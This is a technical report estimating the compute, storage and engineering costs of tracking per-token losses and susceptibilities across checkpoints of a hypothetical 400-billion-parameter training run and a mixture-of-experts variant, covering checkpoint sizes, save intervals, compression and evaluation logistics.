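# The cost of monitoring per-token losses and susceptibilities in large training runs

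## What is measured during training, and the reference run used for costs

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Training adjusts the network's weights, also called parameters, over hundreds of thousands of steps. Engineers track progress mainly by the average loss on the text used in each step, but they can also take two finer measurements. They can repeatedly record the loss on every token of a fixed body of text during training. They can also estimate how each part of the network would respond if a particular token became slightly more frequent in the training data, a response that researchers call a susceptibility. Both measurements take computation, storage and engineering time. Calculating these requirements for models with hundreds of billions of parameters takes some definitions, two rules for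 counting operations and an example run.

### Checkpoints and per-token losses

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. It is enough to evaluate the model but not to resume training, because the optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates) also stores its own variables for each weight. A full training state consists of a checkpoint and these variables. Some open models are released with many checkpoints. Pythia-1B, a model with one billion parameters, has 154. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports measurements of 144 parts of the network at each one.

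The loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it. For a context $x$ (the preceding text), a next token $y$ and weights $w$,

$$\ell_{xy}(w) = -\log p(y \mid x, w).$$

A token's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so a token given probability 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 and one given probability 1/100 has a loss of 4.6. The training loss is the mean of these losses over a batch of text. Because each batch contains new text, the ordinary log of a run almost never contains the same token in the same context twice. Following individual tokens therefore requires a tracked token set, a fixed collection of tokens with their contexts that engineers run through every checkpoint in the same way.

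Tracking per-token losses can reveal changes that the average loss hides. Suppose a news report mentions a Mr Kowalczyk in its first sentence and again in its tenth. At an early checkpoint, the loss on this rare name is as high the second time as the first. Once the network can copy from earlier text, the loss on the second mention might fall from 6 to 1. If one token in a thousand improves this much, the loss on those tokens falls by 5, but the average loss falls by only 0.005, which is too small to notice on a training curve.

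Real runs behave in much this way. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained more than 110 models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters, and for one of them, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, they followed the losses of a fixed validation set from checkpoint to checkpoint. A typical token's loss stayed on a plateau, dropped within a short interval and settled on a lower plateau. They fitted each trajectory with a sigmoid,

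$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\,\bigl[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(a-\tau_i))\bigr],$$

where $a$ is the training step, $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$ the final plateau, $\tau_i$ the centre of the drop, $\Delta_i$ its size and $\lambda_i$ its sharpness. Many tokens had early centres and progressively fewer had late ones. Adding up copies of one common drop shape, each shifted to its own centre, reproduced the smooth decline of the average. In runs with different random seeds the same token dropped at about the same time, so the timing is not an accident of one run. The fit has a limit: a sigmoid has room for one transition only, and a token that the model learns in two stages would come out with a single blurred date. Wang and colleagues present it as a way to extract the main event from a noisy trajectory, and they leave the sign of $\Delta_i$ free so that it can also catch tokens whose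 loss rises again.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, reached a similar view using a different method. They split changes in loss along directions in weight space and found groups of examples that share sudden improvements not visible in the overall loss curve, in both synthetic arithmetic and English text.

### Susceptibilities

Per-token losses show when a change happens during training, but not where in the network. To locate it, we need to look at individual components. A component is a named subset of the weights, such as one attention head (which moves information between positions in the text), one MLP (which then processes each position separately), or a whole layer.

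Suppose that one token, in one context, became slightly more frequent in the training data. Retraining on the altered data would show how a given head adapts, at the price of a training run for every token. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, replaced the retraining with a study of the weight settings around a checkpoint $w^*$. They start from a probability distribution over those settings, the local posterior:

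$$p(w) \propto \exp\Bigl\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Bigr\}.$$

Here $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples. The product $n\beta$ controls how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and $\gamma$ how strongly it favours settings close to the checkpoint. Next comes a quantity tied to the component $C$, its loss change $\phi_C(w) = L(w) - L(w^*)$, where only the weights of $C$ have moved and $L$ is the average loss over the whole data distribution. The susceptibility of $C$ to the token, in the form that Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, use, is then a covariance over the local posterior:

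$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\bigl[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w) - L(w)\bigr].$$

A covariance at an unchanged data distribution can describe the response to a changed one because moving a fraction $h$ of the data's weight onto the token multiplies the posterior probability of each weight setting by a factor proportional to $\exp\{-n\beta h(\ell_{xy}(w)-L(w))\}$. This shifts probability away from settings where the token's loss is high relative to the average and towards settings where it is low. If the component's loss change tends to be high at the settings that lose probability, its expected value falls, to first order by $n\beta h$ times the covariance. Dividing by $n\beta h$ gives the formula.

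Physicists call this identity the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) illustrates it with a simulated magnet, a grid of 400 sites with a wall down the middle that has one gap. At intermediate temperatures, the covariance between a single spin and its own half of the grid is more than 25 times its covariance with the other half. The wall can be detected from the covariances alone, and the hope is that covariances over weights will similarly show how a network is structured.

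In practice, the weight settings come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampling algorithm that takes gradient steps with added noise. A chain is one trajectory from the checkpoint, and a draw is a setting on it at which the software records losses. Restricted sampling moves only one component's weights. In a made-up example, four draws raise the overall loss by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and the token's loss exceeds the overall loss by 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. The covariance is 0.00125, so the susceptibility is −0.00125. Changes to this component that raise the overall loss raise this token's loss even more, so the component evidently helps to predict the token. Baker and colleagues call a negative susceptibility expression and a positive one suppression, but they interpret the signs only after subtracting each component's mean susceptibility over all tokens.

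A susceptibility is a first-order quantity, so it applies only to small changes in the data. The theory also centres the local posterior on a minimum of the loss, which a checkpoint from the middle of a run has not yet reached.

Other choices of observable give related measurements. Replacing the component's loss change with the loss on a second token or example turns the negative covariance into the Bayesian influence function, which relates data to data and does not involve components. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used benchmark losses as observables in a reward model with 9 billion parameters. The local learning coefficient $\lambda$, an older quantity, describes how many directions in weight space the data constrain around a checkpoint. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$. A component's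 susceptibility is roughly the rate at which its learning coefficient changes as the data shift. The Fisher trace is a cruder measure, a single number for how steeply the model's predictions change when a component's weights move.

### What susceptibilities add to the losses

Susceptibilities would not be worth the compute if they repeated what the losses already show. Baker and colleagues checked this in a 3-million-parameter transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Per-token susceptibilities had very small correlations with per-token losses and with the change in a token's loss after switching a head off (ablation).

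A small correlation is weak evidence by itself, since sampling noise would also produce one. The finding is credible because the susceptibilities have a structure that matches earlier knowledge of the model. A principal component analysis, which looks for the main patterns of joint variation, separated the heads that copy from the other heads in four independently trained models. In a passage of legal text, repeated phrases stood out in one head's susceptibilities but not in the passage's losses or ablation results. Gordon and colleagues then computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, treating each token's values across all heads as one vector. Clustering the vectors gave 510 interpretable groups, including sentence openers, exponents and the opening brackets of functions.

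In the same analysis, the first principal component for the 3-million-parameter model accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second, and it was nearly uniform across heads. Most of a full measurement is therefore one response that all the heads share. The differences between heads are the reason for measuring components separately, but they make up only the remaining few per cent, so a budget has to allow for estimates precise enough to resolve them. A result from 3 million parameters is also weak evidence that losses and susceptibilities stay equally unrelated at 400 billion.

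### Two rules for counting operations

Computation here means floating-point operations, single additions or multiplications. When a model reads a token, nearly every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2 operations per parameter per evaluated token. Training adds a backward pass. It computes gradients both for the signals that pass between layers and for the weights themselves, and so costs about twice as much as the forward pass. The total for training is about 6 operations per parameter per token. For $N$ parameters, $D$ training tokens and $E$ evaluated tokens:

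$$\text{training} \approx 6ND, \qquad \text{evaluation} \approx 2NE.$$

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 3.15 × 10²³. Most figures in that list match the rule this closely, so they were probably calculated with it and are weak evidence that it is accurate. A count from the architecture is better evidence. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast models generate text, counts the operations in each matrix product of Llama 3 and also finds two per weight for each token. Its count includes two products that the rule omits, in which attention relates each token to the earlier ones. These products take more operations as the context gets longer. For the largest Llama 3 model, they add about 8 per cent at 8,192 tokens of context, and at around 100,000 tokens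 they equal all the other operations combined. The 2-per-parameter rule is therefore safe for tracked tokens in contexts of a few thousand tokens, but its estimate is too low for very long documents.

### The reference run

The reference run is a hypothetical pretraining run of a dense model, in which every weight works on every token. The model has 400 billion parameters in 126 layers of 128 attention heads, which makes 16,128 heads. It trains on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million, over 90 days. The remaining figures follow:

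- Computation is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.
- The number of steps is 15 trillion divided by 16 million, or about 940,000. At 90 days this leaves 8.3 seconds per step.
- The cluster has to deliver 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. If each GPU sustains 400 teraFLOP/s (4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second), that takes about 11,600 GPUs.
- Running 11,600 GPUs for 90 days comes to 25 million GPU-hours.

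We assume each GPU delivers 400 teraFLOP/s. Faster GPUs would reduce the GPU counts and GPU-hours proportionally but would not change the operation counts.

Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models rather than dense ones. In these models, a router sends each token through only a few of many parallel MLPs, called experts. The mixture-of-experts variant of the reference run has 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active per token, and the same 15 trillion training tokens.

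| | Dense reference run | Mixture-of-experts variant |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 400 billion | 1 trillion |
| Active parameters per token | 400 billion | 50 billion |
| Training operations | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPU-hours at 400 teraFLOP/s | 25 million | 3.1 million |
| Operations per evaluated token | 8 × 10¹¹ | 1 × 10¹¹ |

A checkpoint must contain every expert, so storage scales with the total parameter count. Computation scales with the active parameter count, because each token uses only some of the weights. Compared with the dense run, the variant's checkpoints are 2.5 times as large, and evaluating a token takes an eighth as much computation. The ratio of storage per checkpoint to computation per evaluated token is therefore 20 times as high as for the dense model.

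Both designs resemble real models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a dense model with 405 billion parameters, also with 126 layers of 128 heads, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The variant's nearest match is Ling-1T, described in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025). It has 1 trillion parameters, 51 billion of them active, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Each token passes through 8 of the model's 256 routed experts and one expert that all tokens share.

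The reference run is hypothetical because the developers of the closed frontier models of 2026 publish no figures for training compute. Those models may well be larger than the reference run. Evaluating $E$ tokens over a whole run takes a fraction $2NE/6ND = E/3D$ of the training computation, which does not depend on the parameter count $N$. GPU-hours and storage do grow with the model, and a planner who knows the true size can scale them in proportion.

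## Saving and storing checkpoints

Both measurements need saved copies of the model, and every large training run already produces them. Failures are common when thousands of GPUs run together for months, and after a failure the engineers restart from the last saved state. These checkpoints have to hold the full training state. Each one is much less useful once the next is complete, so the software usually overwrites it. Engineers keep a few older ones in case the loss suddenly jumps, because the standard remedy is to go back to an earlier state and skip the batches that seem to have caused the jump.

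Checkpoints for study must stay readable for months or years, but they need to contain only the weights, since neither per-token losses nor susceptibilities, as defined above, use the optimizer's variables. A monitoring plan therefore adds very little to the data a run writes, but it increases the storage needed.

### Bytes per parameter

Most large runs train in mixed precision. The GPUs compute with 16-bit weights (2 bytes each), while the optimizer works with 32-bit numbers (4 bytes each). The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps three such numbers per weight: a more precise copy of the weight, a running average of its gradient and a running average of the squared gradient. Together these take 12 bytes per weight, or 14 with the 16-bit weight. *FastPersist* (Wang, Ruwase and colleagues, 2024) also gives 14 as a rule of thumb. The optimizer accounts for six sevenths of a full training state. *DataStates-LLM*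 (2026), a paper on checkpointing software, adds that the size of this state grows in proportion to the number of layers but with the square of the model's width, because the large weight matrices have width times width entries.

Published checkpoint sizes agree fairly well with the rule of 14 bytes per parameter. *ExCP* (2024) lists 2.3 TB for GPT-3, or 13.1 bytes per parameter, and the five dense models in the FastPersist tests range from 13.0 to 14.3. Some of this spread may only reflect units, because 14 bytes per parameter becomes 13.0 when sizes are given in binary gigabytes (2³⁰ bytes). *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 106.6 GB for Qwen2.5-7B, or 14 bytes for each of its 7.6 billion parameters. The exception is a mixture-of-experts model in the FastPersist tests, which is listed at 1.8 billion parameters but has a 67 GB checkpoint. That would be 37 bytes per parameter,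 so the listed count probably leaves out some of the experts. A storage estimate based on a model's name therefore depends on which parameters the name counts.

The reference run has 400 billion parameters, so its weights take 0.8 TB at 2 bytes per parameter, and its full training state takes 5.6 TB at 14 bytes per parameter. The mixture-of-experts variant needs 2 TB for weights and 14 TB for the full training state. Training in 8-bit arithmetic does not automatically reduce these sizes. *Every Activation Boosted* describes the Ling 2.0 runs, in which the software converts 16-bit tensors to 8 bits only during the forward and backward passes.

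### How often a run saves for recovery

Frequent saving takes time away from training, and infrequent saving means more work to repeat after a failure. The Ling project balanced the two with a short calculation. Let $s$ be the interval between saves in minutes, $C$ the minutes of training time that one save costs, $F$ the number of failures per day and $A$ the fixed time that each restart takes. The time lost per day, in minutes, is

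$$E(s) = \frac{1440\,C}{s} + \frac{F s}{2} + F A.$$

A day has 1,440 minutes, so the run saves $1440/s$ times and pays $C$ each time. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so the run has to repeat $s/2$ minutes of work. The restart time does not depend on $s$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval:

$$s^* = \sqrt{\frac{2880\,C}{F}}.$$

At this interval, saving and repeated work take equal time, together $\sqrt{2880\,CF}$ or about $54\sqrt{CF}$ minutes per day. (The appendix prints this as 54CF, without the root.) For Ling-1T the project chose 48 minutes. The appendix doesn't give the values of $C$ and $F$ behind this choice, but by the formula $C$ must be 0.8 times $F$. If a save takes 30 seconds, for example, 48 minutes is the right interval for one failure every 1.6 days, and the run loses 15 minutes a day to saving and another 15 to repeated work.

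The 30-second figure comes from Ling-1T, where saving a checkpoint originally took 269 seconds, largely because one GPU had to generate and verify the metadata every time. The metadata depends only on the architecture, so the engineers cached it. Saving became nine times faster, but its share of training time fell only by a factor of three, from 2.43 to 0.82 per cent. The formula suggests why, since the best interval is proportional to the square root of $C$ and so becomes three times shorter when saves become nine times faster. The two published shares imply a save roughly every three hours before the change and every hour after it, so the project seems to have used much of the gain to save more often.

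Larger clusters fail more often. *BITSNAP* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites 8 crashes a day for the training of the largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, the reference run, with 11,600 GPUs, would crash 5.8 times a day. If each save holds up training for 30 seconds, the best interval between saves is 16 minutes, and the run still loses 91 minutes a day, or 6 per cent. If each save holds up training for only 5 seconds, the best interval is about 6 minutes and the run loses 37 minutes a day.

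By this estimate, 48 minutes is a long interval between checkpoints for a run of this size, but it is short for monitoring. In the reference run, it covers about 350 steps and 5.6 billion tokens. A frontier run will probably save checkpoints to protect against failures more often than a monitoring plan could use them.

### What frequent writing costs in training time

The quantity $C$ is how long saving a checkpoint delays training, which can be much shorter than the time until the data are on disk. Weights and optimizer variables change only in the brief update at the end of each step, so the software can copy them to the machine's main memory while the GPUs compute the forward and backward passes, then write them to disk in the background.

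Maurya, Underwood and colleagues built this scheme in *DataStates-LLM* (2024) and tested it on models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, in runs of 5 or 50 steps. They compared it with the default method of the training library DeepSpeed, which stops training until the files are complete, with a conventional background scheme, and with PyTorch's TorchSnapshot. They reported that checkpointing was 3 to 4.2 times faster and training was 1.3 to 2.2 times faster. "Faster checkpointing" here means more data saved per second of interrupted training, not faster disks. With the 7-billion-parameter model, whose steps are short, the advantage shrank as saves became more frequent, because the background writing could no longer keep up.

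FastPersist, from the same year, speeds up writing to disk. Wang and colleagues found that PyTorch's standard save function, running on one GPU, used only about 3 per cent of the available write speed of the machine's solid-state drives. They replaced it with code written for such drives, divided the work among the GPUs that hold identical copies of the model, and overlapped the writing with the next forward and backward pass. On 128 GPUs, checkpoints were written 116 times faster than with the standard function for a model of 0.7 billion parameters, and 28 times faster for one of 13 billion. Saving after every step then slowed training by less than 5 per cent for models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Their figures for up to 2,048 GPUs are projections.

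They also give a condition for saving at every step without delay. The writing speed must be at least the checkpoint's size divided by the time for the forward and backward passes,

$$B \ge \frac{S}{T_F + T_B}.$$

A step of the reference run takes 8.3 seconds, so saving the full 5,600 GB training state at every step requires a write speed of at least 675 GB/s. This is slightly more than the 650 GB/s of the shared file system used in the DataStates-LLM tests. The data could instead be spread over the GPU machines' own drives. With eight GPUs per machine, the reference run has 1,450 machines, so each would have to write 0.47 GB/s. Each machine in the FastPersist tests could reach 24.8 GB/s. Saving at every step therefore looks possible on paper for a run of this size, but the largest models tested had 13 billion parameters for FastPersist and 70 billion for DataStates-LLM.

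Software that Sun and colleagues presented in September 2026 writes less data. It adds up the relative weight changes in each layer and saves the layer, with its optimizer variables, only when the sum passes a threshold or the layer has gone 1,000 steps without a save. After a crash, it assembles a training state from the newest copy of every layer. In tests that fine-tuned models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on one server with eight GPUs, the software could save after every step, and training took 11.7 to 20.0 per cent longer than without any checkpoints. LowDiff, an earlier system that stores the gradients of each step, took up to 1.31 times as long as the new method and wrote up to 22.6 times as much data. The results for larger clusters come from a simulation.

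The 20 per cent is not directly comparable with FastPersist's 5 per cent, because these tests used a shared file system and different models. The method also suits recovery better than monitoring, for two reasons. First, for Qwen2.5-7B it wrote 1,205 GB over 1,692 steps, enough space for 11 complete checkpoints, or one every 150 steps. Keeping a complete checkpoint every 350 steps takes less space. Second, the restored model combines layers from different steps, so it never existed during the run. Sun and colleagues show that training recovers well from such a mixture, with a final loss that differed by at most 0.54 per cent from that of an uninterrupted run. But a drop in a token's loss is hard to date if half the layers come from a hundred steps earlier. These tests also used fine-tuning, which moves weights slowly. The learning rate started at 10⁻⁵, against 1.86 × 10⁻⁴ for the pretraining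 of Ling-1T, and faster-moving layers would pass the threshold more often.

Monitoring adds very little traffic. Copying 0.8 TB of weights to an archive every 48 minutes takes 0.28 GB/s. The copy can read from a recovery checkpoint already on disk, so the GPUs don't have to wait.

### What a run accumulates

A plan's total storage depends on how many checkpoints it keeps and what each contains. The totals below cover two schedules. One keeps 154 checkpoints, as many as Pythia-1B has, and the other keeps all 2,700 checkpoints that a 90-day run saves at 48-minute intervals.

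| | Dense, weights only | Dense, full state | Mixture of experts, weights only | Mixture of experts, full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 0.8 TB | 5.6 TB | 2 TB | 14 TB |
| 154 checkpoints | 123 TB | 862 TB | 308 TB | 2.2 PB |
| 2,700 checkpoints | 2.2 PB | 15 PB | 5.4 PB | 38 PB |

The following estimates assume illustrative prices of $20 per terabyte per month for storage and $2 per GPU-hour, which a planner should replace with contract prices. At these prices, training the dense model costs about $50 million. Storing 154 sets of its weights costs $30,000 a year, which is negligible by comparison. Storing all 2,700 sets of weights costs about $520,000 a year, and storing all 2,700 full training states costs $3.6 million a year, or 7 per cent of the training cost.

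Storing every full training state of the mixture-of-experts variant for a year would cost more than training it, because its checkpoints are larger and its training is cheaper. Training costs about $6.2 million at the same prices, and a year's storage of all 2,700 states costs $9.1 million. Storing 154 sets of weights would still cost only $74,000 a year.

Full training states are worth keeping at a few points so that engineers can resume the run from the middle. They could, for instance, train on slightly altered data and see whether a component responds as predicted from its susceptibility. Adding the optimizer's variables to 10 of the 154 dense checkpoints raises the total storage from 123 to 171 TB.

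The number of files can become a problem before their total size does. In large runs, each GPU typically writes its own part of the checkpoint to separate files. With only one file per GPU, 2,700 checkpoints of the reference run would consist of 31 million files, and Maurya and colleagues warn that large numbers of files can overload the part of the file system that keeps track of them. The files are also divided according to the layout of the training cluster, whereas the evaluation will usually run on fewer GPUs with a different layout. It is sensible to merge the weights into fewer files when copying them to the archive, and to load one archived checkpoint early in the run to confirm that it gives the same losses as the original.

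Open projects have kept checkpoints for different reasons. The 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B are meant for research on training. At 2 bytes per parameter they take only about 0.3 TB, so it was easy to keep them all. The same number of checkpoints from the dense reference run takes 400 times as much space. The Ling 2.0 runs used saved checkpoints in training itself. *Every Activation Boosted* reports that the project merged several checkpoints instead of the usual lowering of the learning rate towards the end of training, and that this improved benchmark results by 1 to 2 per cent. Such a run has to keep several late checkpoints anyway, and they can also be used for monitoring, but a study of when the model learned something needs early checkpoints as well.

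A planner can also avoid most of the storage by evaluating each checkpoint soon after the run writes it and then deleting the weights. The losses on a million tracked tokens take up only 4 MB per checkpoint, at 4 bytes each. But once the weights are gone, nobody can measure losses on additional tokens or susceptibilities at that point in training.

### Compression

Most of the weights in a model barely move from one step to the next. A 16-bit number has few significant digits, so a small update often disappears in rounding and leaves the stored value exactly as it was. Between steps 500 and 501 in the training of GPT-2 Medium, a model with 345 million parameters, Peng and colleagues found a difference of only 15 per cent. Their method stores one complete base checkpoint. For each later one, it stores a single bit per weight to mark whether the value has changed, followed by the changed values.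 If a fraction $f$ of the weights has changed, this takes $1/8 + 2f$ bytes per weight where a plain copy takes 2, and the compression ratio is

$$\frac{2}{1/8 + 2f} = \frac{16}{1 + 16f}.$$

The paper's headline compression ratio for weights is 16, which the formula gives only for a checkpoint in which no weight has changed. The ratio falls to 4.7 when 15 per cent of the weights have changed, and above 93.75 per cent the compressed version is larger than the original. In the tests on GPT-2 Medium, the ratio came close to 16 one step after the base checkpoint and stayed above 8 for the next ten steps.

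Checkpoints for study are much further apart, about 350 steps in the densest schedule above and 6,100 if 154 checkpoints are spread evenly over the reference run. Far more weights will have changed between one and the next. If half of them have, the ratio is 1.8, and if 90 per cent have, it is 1.04. Dividing the archive's size by 16 would therefore underestimate the storage needed. Storing differences also makes the archive fragile, because losing a base checkpoint makes every checkpoint that refers to it unreadable. Compressing each checkpoint separately avoids this. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work that saved up to 21.9 per cent on models such as GPT-2, without losing information, by grouping bytes that tend to be similar.

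The same paper stores the optimizer's variables at lower precision. The software sorts the values into at most 16 clusters and stores each value as an 8-bit code within its cluster, plus 4 bits for the cluster's number. This reduces 32 bits to 12, a theoretical ratio of 2.67, but the paper reports about 2. These variables make up most of a full training state, so they limit the overall gain. With a ratio of 16 for the weights and 2 for the rest, 14 bytes per parameter become 6.1, and the 5.6 TB of the reference run become 2.5 TB. This compression loses information. Resuming GPT-2 Medium from a compressed state affected the convergence of the loss by about 4.5 per cent. The largest model in any of these tests had 7 billion parameters.

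Storing differences reproduces the weights exactly, and per-token losses depend only on the weights, so this method cannot change the losses measured at a saved checkpoint. Its compressed optimizer variables do affect any run that resumes from that checkpoint. Other methods compress the weights lossily, by rounding them to 8 bits or setting many of them to zero. Peng and colleagues cite compression ratios of up to 70 for *ExCP*, which removes both weights and optimizer variables. They add that a run resumed from such a checkpoint can show a sudden jump in its loss and need hundreds or thousands of steps to recover. This claim needs independent confirmation because they are describing a competing method.

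A smooth average loss curve would not show that such methods are safe for monitoring. If compression changes the weights by a small amount $\delta$, the loss on token $i$ changes by approximately $g_i \cdot \delta$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of that token's loss. The average loss changes by approximately $\bar{g} \cdot \delta$, where $\bar{g}$ is the average of these gradients. Late in training, optimization has made $\bar{g}$ small, but the gradients for single tokens can still be large and point in different directions. Compression can therefore raise some tokens' losses and lower others while the average hardly changes. The BitSnap and LayerCheck tests track the overall training loss, and LayerCheck's also include benchmark scores, but neither set of tests shows how much the losses on single tokens change.

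A project can measure the effect of compression with little compute by running the tracked token set through a few checkpoints before and after compressing them. If the losses typically shift by around 0.02 and the drops of interest are larger than 1, compression is harmless for dating those drops, though it may still hide slow changes. But rounding the weights to 8 bits would halve the archive of 154 dense checkpoints and save only about $15,000 a year at the assumed price, which is a weak reason to add a source of error to every later measurement.

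## Evaluating the same tokens at every checkpoint

Losses from two checkpoints are comparable only if nothing but the weights has changed between the evaluations, so the engineers must fix everything else before the run starts. They choose the texts, tokenize them once and save the token IDs, because a later version of the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) might split a name like Kowalczyk differently. They also fix the context length, which affects where texts are cut. If a cut falls between the first and second mention of Kowalczyk, the model can no longer copy the name, and the loss on the second mention goes up although the weights are the same. Finally, they fix how documents are packed into sequences. Short documents usually share a sequence, and unless the software blocks attention between them, a token's loss can depend on which document comes first.

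At each checkpoint, the software runs each saved sequence through the model in a single forward pass. The model receives the real text rather than its own predictions, and each prediction depends only on earlier tokens, so one pass gives a loss for every token except the first. Ten million tokens make about 2,440 sequences of 4,096 tokens. The software should use 32-bit numbers to compute the losses from the model's outputs. The common 16-bit format BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/32 between 4 and 8, so rounding can shift a loss in that range by up to 0.016.

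Each set of losses also needs a record of the weights that produced it. The run's name and the step may not be enough, because files can be damaged. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes the training of a 120-billion-parameter model in which a saving error corrupted the checkpoint from step 3,009, so the next stage of training had to start from step 2,909. A checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, can reveal this kind of damage if the software calculates it from the weights in memory before writing them. A checksum calculated from the finished file would only show that later copies match the damaged one. The record should also include a checksum of the token file, the software versions, the GPU type, the batch shape and the way the model was split across GPUs.

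### The cost of one evaluation

The two rules for counting operations give $2Nq$ for one evaluation of $q$ tracked tokens and $6ND$ for training. Each evaluation therefore takes a fraction $2Nq/6ND = q/(3D)$ of the training computation, and $K$ checkpoints take $K$ times as much. For both the dense reference run and its mixture-of-experts variant, evaluating 10 million tracked tokens uses 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ of the training computation per checkpoint. The total is 0.003 per cent for 154 checkpoints and 0.06 per cent for 2,700.

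For the dense model, one evaluation takes 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 5.6 GPU-hours at 400 teraFLOP/s. That speed is realistic for current hardware. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a utilisation of 38 to 41 per cent for Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 GPUs, which is 376 to 406 teraFLOP/s per GPU, given a nominal peak of about 990. At the assumed $2 per GPU-hour, one evaluation costs $11, so 154 evaluations cost $1,700 and 2,700 cost $30,000.

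The cost becomes noticeable only with much larger sets. Wang and colleagues, in their study of stepwise token learning, tracked a billion randomly sampled tokens through the training of a 290-million-parameter model. They chose training data based on when the tokens' losses dropped, and the validation loss then fell 11 per cent faster. Tracking a billion tokens in the reference run would cost 0.3 per cent of training for 154 checkpoints but 6 per cent, or $3 million, for 2,700. A later section on sampling covers how many tokens a plan needs.

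### What to store for each token

The forward pass produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the loss uses only one of them. The following sizes assume 10 million tracked tokens, a vocabulary of 128,000, and 2 bytes per number in a full distribution or hidden vector.

| Stored for each token | One checkpoint | 154 checkpoints | 2,700 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 40 MB | 6.2 GB | 108 GB |
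| Loss and the 20 highest probabilities | 1.6 GB | 253 GB | 4.4 TB |
| Final hidden vector (width 16,384) | 328 GB | 50 TB | 885 TB |
| Full distribution | 2.6 TB | 394 TB | 6.9 PB |

Losses alone are enough to show when a token's loss dropped, to find tokens that the model learned and then forgot, and to average over any group of tokens chosen later. They do not show which wrong tokens the model gave high probability. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a stage in the training of Pythia-160M when the model's accuracy at choosing between two names in a sentence fell below chance and then recovered, while its mean loss on a fixed text sample fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.80 at step 5,000. Finding such an episode in stored records requires the probabilities of both the right and the wrong name, and the 20 most probable tokens will usually include both.

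Full distributions also allow exact comparisons between two checkpoints, for example by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and they give the loss for any other next token. But the full distributions for one checkpoint take three times as much space as the dense model's weights. Storing them costs $51 a month at the assumed price of $20 per terabyte, while recomputing them from a saved checkpoint costs $11. The final hidden vector takes less space, and the whole distribution can be calculated from it using the output matrix, but storing it for two months also costs more than recomputing it. If the project keeps the weights, storing only the losses and the top 20 makes sense. Summary numbers, such as the entropy of the distribution and the rank of the right token, add only 4 bytes each and are easiest to calculate while the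 full distribution is still in memory.

None of these records shows which experts a mixture-of-experts model used. *Router Drift Control* (2026) gives an example in which two experts produce the same output for a given input, so swapping them leaves every probability unchanged, although training would then update different weights. Anyone who wants to study routing has to store the expert choices separately. For a model that uses 8 of 256 experts in each of 80 layers, this takes 640 bytes per token, or 6.4 GB per checkpoint.

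### Loading the model

Loading a checkpoint's weights can take longer than evaluating the tokens. The dense model's weights take up 0.8 TB, which requires two machines with eight 80 GB GPUs each. These 16 GPUs evaluate 10 million tokens in 21 minutes. If each machine reads half of the weights over a 25 gigabit per second storage link, loading takes another 2 minutes. With only a million tracked tokens, evaluation would take as long as loading. The mixture-of-experts variant needs four machines for its 2 TB of weights, which take 2.7 minutes to load, while evaluating the tokens takes only 1.3 minutes. Adding machines doesn't help much, since every additional copy of the model has to load all the weights.

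The 25-gigabit link comes from a real cluster described in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), where one project tested every pretraining checkpoint on about 60 datasets, originally as separate jobs. Loading slowed sharply when eight jobs on one machine shared the link, and evaluation jobs waited longer in the queue than any other kind. The engineers then loaded the model into main memory once per machine for all the jobs to read, moved the scoring to CPUs, and scheduled the jobs by their expected length. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model and 63 datasets, these changes together made the evaluation 1.3 times faster on one machine and 1.8 times faster on four. For the dense reference model, 60 separate jobs would read 48 TB per checkpoint, so a monitoring plan should run the tracked tokens and any benchmarks in one job.

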